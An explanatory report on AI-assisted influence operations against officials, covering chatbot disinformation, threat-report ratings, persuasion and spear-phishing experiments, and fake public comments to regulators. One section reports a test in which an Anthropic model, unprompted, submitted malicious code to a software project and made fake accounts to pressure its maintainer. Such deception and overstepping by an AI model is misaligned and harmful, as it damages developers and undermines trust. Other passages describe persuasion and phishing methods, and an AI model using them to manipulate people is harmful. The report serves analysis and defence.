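An aide who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is using it as an adviser, so an operator may try to influence its answers. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network appears to publish for this purpose. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower figures in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. In their tests, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed.

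The results probably differ because the tests asked different questions. Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots fall back on such websites mainly when reliable sources have written little about a subject. That is reassuring for a voter who asks about a famous war, but less so for officials, who often need to know about an obscure company or a minor clause. Both tests used models that are now well out of date.

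Chatbots have also repeated a fake video about the Texas politician James Talarico, so the problem isn't limited to Russian propaganda. Neither example shows that a chatbot misled an official. According to Brandt, Meta found people connected with the Burke Institute operation trying to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting platforms. An AI research tool that searched those platforms could then present the papers to an aide alongside real scholarship.

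### An AI model that made its own fake accounts

In all these cases a person decided to deceive someone. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model chose to deceive people without being told to. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and some of its usual safeguards were off. The institute said no harm resulted.

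The behaviour resembles the attack on xz, in which invented users wore down Lasse Collin. This was a single test under unusual conditions, so it does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But investigators who find a group of fake accounts can no longer assume that a person thought of creating them.

### What the Breakout ratings count

OpenAI rated the three operations it reported on the Breakout Scale, and Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. The last column of the table shows what each company reported about contact with decision-makers or people in their circles.

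| Operation | Category | How far it spread | Contact with decision-makers or a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | 5 | News reports, fact-checks and official denials in several countries | A member of the European Parliament and the Bolivian government reacted |
| Bogus Bylines | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Editors accepted articles; no official known |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | 4 | Daily broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news | Material prepared for the presidency's spokesperson |
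| International Burke Institute | 3 (lower end) | Several platforms, with some signs of real readers | Possible appearances at conferences |
| UAE-directed operation | 3 | Several social media platforms | Files on 18 European legislators; delivery of testimony unconfirmed |
| Three Iranian state-aligned bodies | 3 | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Databases naming international officials |
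| Fake news for rural supporters of Bangladesh's Awami League | 3 | Videos on three platforms | None reported |
| Cloned activist and related Iranian opposition campaign | 2 | The group's own media and supporting accounts | Live conversations with the activist's contacts |
| Malaysian election platform | 2 | Fake accounts and a fake news site | Sought a contract with the regulator |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | 2 | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites, with little response | None reported |
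| Kenyan campaign praising the energy minister | 1 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | None reported |

The scale measures spread and does not count private conversations, so the ratings do not reflect how close an operation came to someone's private circle. The account impersonating the activist talked with people who believed they knew him, yet the campaign is in Category 2, below a set of Bangladeshi videos for which Anthropic found no wider audience.

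Anthropic says it would need evidence of broad public attention or policy impact to rate the UAE operation above Category 3. This is a reasonable way to avoid exaggeration, but the rating would be the same if one of the 18 European legislators had quietly dropped an amendment because of the operation.

A high rating can also mislead. Dark Clark reached Category 5 partly because a politician spoke publicly, regardless of whether the story had changed the politician's views. Category 4 covers both a national radio audience in the Central African Republic and a set of articles that few readers responded to.

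The operation that Anthropic did not rate may have reached the most people. Four accounts used Claude to prepare material for Russian state outlets such as RT and Sputnik, which already had large audiences. Anthropic could match only a few items to what the outlets published, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and could not tell how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

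To assess operations against officials, investigators would need to record, for example, whether a named person received the message, replied, repeated it to the official or changed their advice. AI companies usually can't see any of this. Recipients could supply some of it if they found out they had been deceived and were willing to say so.

### Which operations become public

Published cases are not a random sample. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. This selection makes the average operation look more sophisticated than it is. Johnson reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category 1 or 2, so Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines are exceptions.

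Other selection effects work in the opposite direction. A company can detect only what people do with its own models, so it can't see an operator who runs a downloaded model. Bulk production is also easier to notice than a few careful letters. The Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, and the Bangladeshi one rotated through 29 accounts and named the program "fake_news_3.py". Linvill told NPR that Dark Clark's operators used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. A more disciplined group might do the same work without revealing it to a chatbot.

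Evidence about impersonation has a further bias, because a case becomes known only if the target notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impostors approach 100 officials and deceive 20 of them. Half of the other 80 report the attempt, but only one of the 20 victims discovers the deception and reports it. The public would then hear about 40 failures and one success, and would conclude that impostors succeed about 2% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. The Wiles and Rubio cases are therefore good evidence that alert recipients can spot an impostor, but not of how often they do.

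The cases can show that a method exists, and sometimes that it failed on a particular occasion, but not how common it is or how often it works. This limits warnings about AI as much as reassurances. Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports routinely, as social media companies have learned to do. Regular reports would make rates easier to estimate if they also counted the unremarkable cases that companies now leave out. Even a complete count would miss operators who never used the companies' models.

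## Whether conversation with AI changes minds, and whether tailoring helps

Investigators who expose an influence operation rarely learn whether its messages changed anyone's mind. Experimenters can measure this, because they choose who talks to an AI system and ask for opinions before and after. Their experiments now show fairly consistently that a conversation with AI can persuade people, but the results are much less consistent on whether tailoring the message to the individual helps.

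### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid 76,977 British adults to discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group, so a typical participant might go from 40 to about 49 and still lean slightly against the position. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

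Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to later rounds of training. They also raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, by having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. An operator can therefore run a persuasive model without relying on a commercial one whose developer might notice.

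Of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the best model, training, strategy and tailoring could move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who disagreed at the start.

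The most persuasive versions were also less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but about 30% of claims in the most persuasive combination were inaccurate. When the newer GPT-4o release was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The errors may simply be a by-product of making many claims.

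People proved harder to persuade in a real presidential election. Before the 2024 vote, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Nature*, December 2025). In the journal's commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained a month later. That is small, but larger than the average effect of a political advertisement.

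Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100, according to Scientific American. The chatbots shifted ratings of candidates by ten points on average, Brewminate reports. The effect also reached double figures in a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. A plausible explanation for these larger effects is that few Americans still had an open mind about Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, but real operators do not give that warning.

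### Newer models against skilled people

The models in those studies are now old. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against people who had good reason to try hard, since the best performers could win £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

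| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who returned to practice against the AI for two four-hour sessions still trailed it by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to a human's message length and speed, about 50 words per message with a minute and a half between messages. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply.

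The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. This means that lying brings no particular benefit in ordinary persuasion, but if an operator needs an adviser to believe one specific falsehood, it may pass unnoticed among accurate claims.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. The share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants was 20 percentage points higher than in the control group after a conversation, and 13.5 points higher after a video of 30 to 60 seconds. A chat takes longer than a video, so part of the gap may reflect the extra attention. Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to use facts made OpenAI's models much less persuasive but some others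 more persuasive, so the advice from 2025 does not hold for every model.

Most of the effect fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested participants five to ten months after their contest between AI and human experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. Fading makes lasting persuasion much harder, but it matters very little when an adviser only has to hold a view until a vote a few days away.

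A change of opinion may not lead to action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not gather the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach, among the best at changing opinions, was the worst of eight at getting people to sign. The additional signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. An operator might likewise find it easier to get a sympathetic adviser to act than to convert a hostile one.

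### Persuasion in everyday use

All these participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some who had used the normal version had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

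The secret version shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues converted these effects into votes by treating a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a ballot. Out of every 100 people, the open conversation put 21 more on the chatbot's side. The secret version's eight weeks of hints put about one more there, with a margin of error that includes zero.

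One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people with the secret version never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Another is that the hints were weak, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more chances to argue were no more persuaded than the others. Users also rated the secret version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

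This strongly supports the sceptics' argument that access and attention limit persuasion more than the quality of the text does. It applies most directly to a company, or an intruder, that wants to steer the chatbot an official's staff already use. An aide who asks about policy all day would give such a chatbot many more openings than these participants did. The effect was about three times as large among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, although the researchers made that comparison afterwards and do not treat it as causal. If the pattern is real, a hint on the morning of a decision would influence it more than weeks of earlier hints.

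A persona posing as a lobbyist or researcher can raise its subject in the first sentence, as real lobbyists do, and the adviser will expect it to have an opinion. The difficulty is getting the adviser to reply at all.

### Why studies of tailoring disagree

Tailoring covers several techniques, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) uses an older classification that separates two of them. One attracts attention by signalling that a message is meant for the reader, as when a greeting mentions their dissertation. The other matches the message's content to whatever drives the reader's behaviour, as when an argument is built around their fear of unemployment.

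The largest direct test, a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that tailoring made little difference to how persuasive an argument was. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes nine further facts, such as age and party. Across all versions, tailoring added an average of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and never more than one point. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that both that study and Lin's attributed the persuasion to the amount of information rather than to tailoring.

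A smaller and widely cited experiment appeared to find the opposite. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including education and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up closer to their opponent's side were 81% higher with GPT-4 that had those facts than with a human who did not. Put another way, when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with those facts was the more persuasive one 64% of the time.

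That comparison sets an AI with personal data against a person without it, so it can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of using an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it isolates tailoring. The paper originally reported a significant difference there too, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) acknowledged a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is that tailoring raised the odds by 49%, with a range from a fall of 3% to a rise of 128%, so the difference could be due to chance. Human debaters who received the same data did no better than those who didn't. The experiment still shows that a tailored AI can beat an ordinary person in a short debate, but not whether tailoring was the reason.

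*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* cited evidence that tailoring adds little to a single message, but suggested that it might help more in a dialogue. The result of 0.43 points gives that idea little support. A likely explanation is that a chatbot with no file on someone still learns their objections as they type them, so a file tells it little new. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

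Tailoring also requires accurate information about the person. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals for a charity raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An operator with an inaccurate profile of an adviser could therefore do worse than one with no profile.

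Finally, researchers measure different things. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT tailored to traits such as personality and political orientation were effective in marketing, politics and health. It measured, among other things, what people intended to do, which can change more easily than a policy opinion. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked language models for advice every day for five days. Personalised models changed how participants sought advice and shared information, but the researchers did not test whether those models were better at changing minds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation, so more of the evidence may come from such indirect measures than readers would expect from the number of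 papers.

### Deceptive emails to named people

Tailoring has a much larger effect on whether people respond to a message at all. The best evidence comes from spear phishing, in which someone writes a deceptive message for one person, usually to gain access to an account.

In an early study, *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), Julian Hazell had OpenAI's models write messages addressed to more than 600 British members of parliament. Hazell did not send them, so the study showed that the models could write such messages but not whether any politician would respond.

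Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent phishing emails to 101 participants. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated ones and 56% when a person helped the AI. The software's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases. The groups had only about 25 people on average, so each of the higher click rates has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, and the experiment cannot show that AI exactly matches experts. The results date from 2024 or earlier, as the team first released them that year in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

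A far larger experiment has since confirmed that tailoring works here. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested about 7,700 people in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented in August 2026. Recipients clicked on tailored AI emails almost three times as often as on generic ones, whether people or AI had written the generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, an account by BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, gives the factor as 2.4. Comparing tailored emails with generic ones isolates the effect of tailoring much better than comparing an AI with a person. Emails that people crafted by hand still worked best.

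Tailoring cost about three cents per email, so tailoring one email to each of the 300 associates in the hypothetical campaign described earlier would cost about $9. According to BIFOLD, the real effect may be larger than the measured one because the researchers used simple models and the participants had received security training and knew they were in a study.

A deceiver might also use the names of people the target knows. BIFOLD gives the example of an email that seems to come from a colleague and mentions a current project. A familiar name might make a stranger's message look genuine, so an official's circle could be useful to a deceiver even if nobody in it has been deceived.

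Getting someone to click a link is much easier than changing their mind. A click takes a second, and people usually click because they mistake who sent the message, whereas a policy opinion may rest on years of experience. The phishing results are evidence that AI can cheaply get a first response from a named person, and the conversation experiments are evidence of how it might then influence that person's opinions. None of these studies tested both steps on the same people.

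AI can also help block such messages. Heiding and colleagues found that an older Claude model classified 381 emails with 97% accuracy and never flagged a legitimate one. A friendly note from an invented academic, with no link or request, would probably give a filter less evidence of deception.

### What carries over to officials and their advisers

None of these experiments tried to change the minds of officials, their staff or subject experts, so any figure for advisers is an extrapolation. The elite debaters and canvassers took part as persuaders, and the messages to members of parliament were never sent. An experiment that sent AI-written letters to American legislators comes closer, but it measured whether they replied rather than whether they changed their minds.

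As a simple estimate, if the 15 associates around an official in the invented campaign responded like the participants in Velez's experiment, one open conversation with each would persuade about three of them to take the operator's side. If the effect faded as it did in Hackenburg's follow-up, fewer than one would still hold that view ten months later. Three out of 15 could be enough to make a false claim look widely accepted for a week or two, but there are several reasons to doubt that advisers would respond like paid volunteers.

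The first is attention. In the contest with human experts, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid for that time. An adviser can stop reading after one line. A persona that poses as a human also has to write like one, which removes the advantage AI had over expert debaters. The operator still has a persuader as good as a coached debating champion, available for any number of conversations at once. Busy people have less time to listen to a false claim but also less time to check it, and no experiment has measured which matters more.

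Participants also had little at stake. Moving a slider has no consequences for the participant, and even signing a petition has few. A minister who changes position in public may have to explain it to the party, the press and the groups that supported the old policy. An adviser can change their mind in private with far fewer consequences, which is one reason an operator might start with advisers.

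Expertise should help people resist AI persuasion, but the experiments provide only limited evidence of how much. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both groups were members of the public, and a civil servant who has worked on pensions for 20 years could recognise a false figure that they missed. However, officials and their aides often deal with subjects outside their expertise, where they may respond more like the participants.

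Motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing views and resist what does not, probably protects officials on the issues that define their party. The small effects on support for Harris and Trump suggest this, as does Salvi's experiment, in which the tailored AI had no statistically clear advantage on the topics people felt most strongly about. The protection is weaker for a technical clause on which nobody has a settled view. Motivated reasoning can also help a deceiver, because congressional aides tended to misjudge their constituents in line with their own opinions, and it takes very little skill to persuade an aide with a fabricated report that fits what they already believe.

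The largest gap in the evidence concerns trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows. An adviser who hears one thing from an eloquent new contact and another from a colleague of ten years will probably believe the colleague. The nearest evidence on whether software can earn similar trust comes from Velez's experiment, where participants' trust in the assistant rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. They knew it was a chatbot and mostly used it for errands, so a persona that offers friendship or inside information might do better. An operator who imitates an existing friend does not have to build that trust, and the impostors who posed as Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio were relying on this.

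## Whether officials act on manufactured public opinion

An operator who cannot win over an official's friends or advisers can try inventing constituents instead. Congressional offices tally their mail, so a forged letter can have some influence even if nobody finds it persuasive.

### AI-written letters to state legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators' offices would answer AI-written letters as often as letters written by people. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on those letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, four or five each. The reply rate was only about two percentage points lower for the AI's letters than for the students', they report in Brookings' *How generative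 AI impacts democratic engagement*.

| Topic | Reply rate for AI-written letters, compared with students' letters |
|---|---|
| Gun control, health policy | Virtually identical |
| Education | Higher, but the difference could be due to chance |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | Lower, by about 4 points |

Some of the AI's letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, a legislator wrote back to ask whether the name was right, and added that names like Corey and Leslie can belong to men or women. The legislator had noticed the error but looked for an innocent explanation. Kreps and Kriner advised offices to be wary of letters that lack details about the district, but a current model can easily look up such details, including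 which local hospital is closing.

Kreps and Kriner used replies to measure whether an office found a letter credible, but replies are a much weaker measure of whether the letter had any influence. Many offices send a standard reply. When lobbyists emailed legislators in experiments between 2016 and 2018, some offices thanked them for "sharing your views" and then praised education in general without taking a position on the specific programme. An office can also add a letter to its tally without answering it, so reply rates could understate or overstate the influence of letters.

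The experiment also lacked a control group of legislators who received no letters. It could therefore show that GPT-3 was nearly as good as a student at getting a reply, but not that either kind of letter changed a vote. Even a perfect imitation would have no effect on an issue where genuine letters make no difference.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) build on the experiment in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, but they study how the use of AI, and people's awareness of it, affects political attitudes and behaviour.

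Some legislators may pay little attention to public opinion, whether real or fake. In a field experiment for his doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, Joshua Kalla found that most state legislators showed little interest in learning what their constituents thought. That makes them less likely to change their minds because of many fake letters. But legislators who never look at polls also can't use them to check whether the letters reflect what constituents think.

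### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The most prominent real case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years working on two rules to move sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric. The rules would have set targets for electric models, rising from 30% of sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. In June 2025 the board rejected them 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

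Before the vote, the agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells software for advocacy campaigns and has advertised it as "AI-powered". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign. GovTech also ran the article, under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

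Agency staff became suspicious and contacted 172 of the people whose names were on the emails. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. With so few replies, the share of those contacted who had not sent a message could be anywhere from less than 2% to 99%. The replies could overstate or understate the misuse, because people whose names were misused had a reason to complain but may also have taken the agency's query for spam. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules separately reached four more people on the list, and all four denied sending an email.

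Other details looked wrong. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages supposedly from different people had the same CiviClick email address. The shared address could be how the software delivers mail, but it makes the senders harder to check. The agency said it had too few answers to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

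CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had said that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region, or about one email for every 25 people contacted. After the newspaper's report, he denied that the company had used AI in this campaign but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The company also denies sending comments without people's consent. The Sierra Club doubts the denial about AI, but nobody has published evidence that settles the matter.

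The consent of the people named on the emails matters more than whether AI wrote them. A constituent who signs a letter they asked a chatbot to write is expressing a real opinion, but signing a neighbour's name is forgery even if the letter was typed by hand. In March 2026 lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The state passed a law on fake comments the same year.

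### Whether the emails changed the vote

Klink said in a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide". But a sponsored article is advertising, and a consultant gains clients by taking credit for a victory. People inside the agency also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. They are better placed to know than Klink, although staff who have just lost two years' work may prefer to blame a suspicious campaign rather than their own proposal. The agency's spokeswoman would not say whether the emails had any influence, and neither GovTech nor Takemura quotes a board member who attributes a vote to the emails.

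The board had several other reasons to reject the rules:

- The US attorney in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, warned in the weeks before the vote that the federal government would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. A federal appeals court had already struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.
- Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count.
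- About 250 people took part in the board meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and the upgrades their homes would need.
- Southern California Gas and its allies ran a separate campaign that wrongly described the rules as a ban, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026).

If two members had changed their minds, the result would have been reversed. The emails could plausibly have been decisive, but so could any of the other pressures. To separate their effects, an investigator would need to know how each member planned to vote before the emails arrived and what changed afterwards. The case does show that a public body can receive thousands of comments of doubtful origin, fail to verify them and decide before anyone outside has found out who organised them.

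Even proof that the emails affected the vote would not show that deception caused the effect. If the emails changed two votes but nearly all the senders had agreed to take part, the gas industry would have won by mobilising real opponents, as campaigns on every side try to do.

### Cases in the Bay Area, North Carolina and Ohio

Far fewer comments may be enough. Air regulators around San Francisco were considering rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. A business group, the Bay Area Council, paid a software company that uses AI to send the regulators emails. They received at least 85, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not sent one. In spring 2026 the regulators' staff recommended a one-year delay, and the council claimed victory.

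Like the vote in Los Angeles, this sequence proves little about cause. Green also reports that Chevron, an oil company that belongs to the council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council would not say what the money was for, and at least some of the emails were sent in 2025, before that payment. Still, 85 emails can look like strong local feeling to a regulator who usually receives a handful, without looking as suspicious as 20,000 would.

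A campaign in North Carolina seems not to have helped its client. In July 2025 the seven commissioners of Forsyth County began receiving emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion by Williams, an energy company. One commissioner, Dan Besse, counted between 1,000 and 1,500. The emails were nearly identical, some arrived at 3 a.m., and one came from an address beginning "sexdemon". Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reports that two commissioners wrote back to some of the supposed senders, who said they had not sent anything. The board's Republican chair said the supposed senders did not even know what the pipeline was.

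Williams said that local residents had chosen to send the emails. But one of its employees told the commissioners that people had opted in on the "holistic basis" of supporting energy infrastructure, and would not confirm that every sender had agreed to the specific message. Williams said it had used CiviClick, whose chief executive described the company as merely "a conduit".

The commissioners voted unanimously to ask federal regulators to refuse the permit unless Williams resolved their safety and environmental concerns. Besse said the sloppy emails had not caused this outcome but had not helped. Events in neighbouring counties support that view, as opposition was growing regardless of the emails. WFAE (2025) reported that Guilford County had passed a milder resolution in June, before the emails began, and that Davidson County withdrew its earlier support in December after residents raised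 environmental concerns.

A developer seeking to build a large solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio, found at least 34 public comments from people who had apparently given false names or lied about living there, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* The state's Power Siting Board acknowledged the problem but refused the permit in March 2026, saying there was substantial opposition even without those comments.

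The board relied heavily on the position of local governments. Its staff had recommended approval in December because one of the three townships involved was neutral. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that one trustee in that township then changed sides, the trustees voted 2 to 1 against the project, and the staff reversed their recommendation. Nobody has suggested that anyone deceived the trustee, who disliked the staff's report. But the trustee's change of mind affected the outcome far more visibly than dozens of false comments did.

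### What AI adds to fake comments

Campaigners could fabricate millions of comments even before modern language models existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them for faster access to customers. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

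Fake comments came from both sides. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments for repeal, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit real people with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of the firms made up people's consent. The attorney general found no evidence that the internet providers knew about the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). A 19-year-old student used an automated script to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules.

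The FCC repealed the rules later that year. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, had favoured repeal from the start, so the docket is poor evidence that fake comments change decisions, but it is a useful baseline for judging what AI can add.

The biggest change is that a language model can word each comment differently. Only 6% of the comments in 2017 were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of all submissions, so anyone who sorted the comments could see that something was wrong. Sorting would not expose a campaign whose comments were varied by a model, which would look like thousands of people who had reached the same view independently.

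The messages also become more plausible, because each invented writer can have an age, a job and a grievance that fit the neighbourhood. The emails in Forsyth County failed on both counts, since they were nearly identical and some were sent in the names of people who had never heard of the project. A model could have fixed the wording but not the names, because officials can still catch comments sent in real people's names by writing back to ask, as the commissioners did.

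AI reduces the cost of mass commenting less than one might expect. The industry group paid about 49 cents per comment, while tailoring an email with AI cost about three cents in the recent phishing study by Czybik and colleagues. At that price, 8.5 million different comments would cost roughly $255,000. But the group was paying mainly for names and consent, which a language model cannot supply. Sending millions of comments was already cheap for someone who did not care about consent, such as the student with the script. The savings matter most to a campaign that wants every comment to be different, which would once have required hiring a great many writers.

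The Southern California emails are weak evidence about AI for the same reason. If CiviClick's denial is true, the campaign used methods that were available in 2017. It would still show how exposed the agency was. The agency's check of 172 names failed because people did not reply, so getting past it would not have required better writing.

The attorney general also found that the industry's 2017 campaign had sent about half a million fake letters to Congress, according to CircleID's *Millions of net neutrality comments received by FCC were fake* (2021). Offices that tally their mail by issue would have had to count these letters or find a way to exclude them.

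### How lobbyists, staff and colleagues influence legislators

Experiments on honest lobbying help show whether influencing officials through people they know is more effective than sending them comments from strangers. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists briefed randomly chosen legislators about pending bills and budget items that mattered to their clients. The researchers then measured whether those legislators were more likely to support the proposals publicly, by cosponsoring a bill or posting about it on Twitter.

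| Who provided the information | What counted as support | Without the information | With it | Difference after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate for veterans, 2016 | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 |
| Legislative staffer, 2016 | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 |
| College's own lobbyist, 2016 | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 |
| The same lobbyist, 2017 | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 |
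| President of a trade association, 2018 | Tweeting | 0% | 0% | 0 |

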